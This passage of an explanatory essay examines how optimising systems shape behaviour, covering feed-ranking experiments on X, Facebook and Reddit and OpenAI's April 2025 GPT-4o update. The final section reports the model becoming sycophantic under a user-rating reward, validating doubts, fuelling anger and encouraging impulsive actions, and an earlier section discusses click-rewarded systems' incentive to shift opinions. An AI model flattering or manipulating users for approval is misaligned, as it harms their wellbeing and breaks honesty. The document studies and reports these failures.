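Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after ranking was turned off. If so, turning off an optimiser does not undo the changes it has already made. This might also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned ranking off, found no effect on political attitudes. However, ranking was the default on X, so the quarter of participants who started on the chronological feed had probably chosen it. Part of the difference may come from the kind of people who make that choice.

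Changing what the software ranks for has also had small effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X feeds over six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, most of which favoured posts likely to bridge political divides. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the platforms would have lost little engagement. But participants also reported slightly fewer good experiences, which suggests that the new objectives were imperfect proxies too. The extension worked only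 on desktop computers, which may have limited its effects.

Feed ranking causes only some of the harm. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment with 8 million social media users in India that replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for a month. People saw fewer toxic posts but were more likely to share the ones they saw, so some users evidently want such posts regardless of the ranking.

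The experiment on X shows that a feed can change opinions. Everitt and colleagues identified an incentive to do this in systems rewarded for clicks, but the experiment does not show that the software acted on that incentive. The change in opinions could be a side effect of ranking each post by its immediate appeal, which requires no causal model of how opinions change. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare the existing software with a version that is not rewarded for later engagement.

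### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It did not report how many people the update harmed, if any.

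The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. If so, the model learned a real cause of high ratings, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company's mistake was giving the ratings too much weight. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report testing each one's effect on flattery separately. Its account also doesn't show whether the model represented users' likely approval or had only acquired a more agreeable style.

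OpenAI's standard tests before release found no serious problem, though none of them specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their responses with those of people using the old one. These users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

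An A/B test is much like the randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. This one probably gave an accurate result, since the new model did please people in the short term, but it failed as a safety check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A hospital trial would fail in the same way if it compared how accurate the predictions were instead of how many patients survived.

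OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and would be willing to block a release because of testers' concerns, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should penalise flattery only if users soon tire of it.
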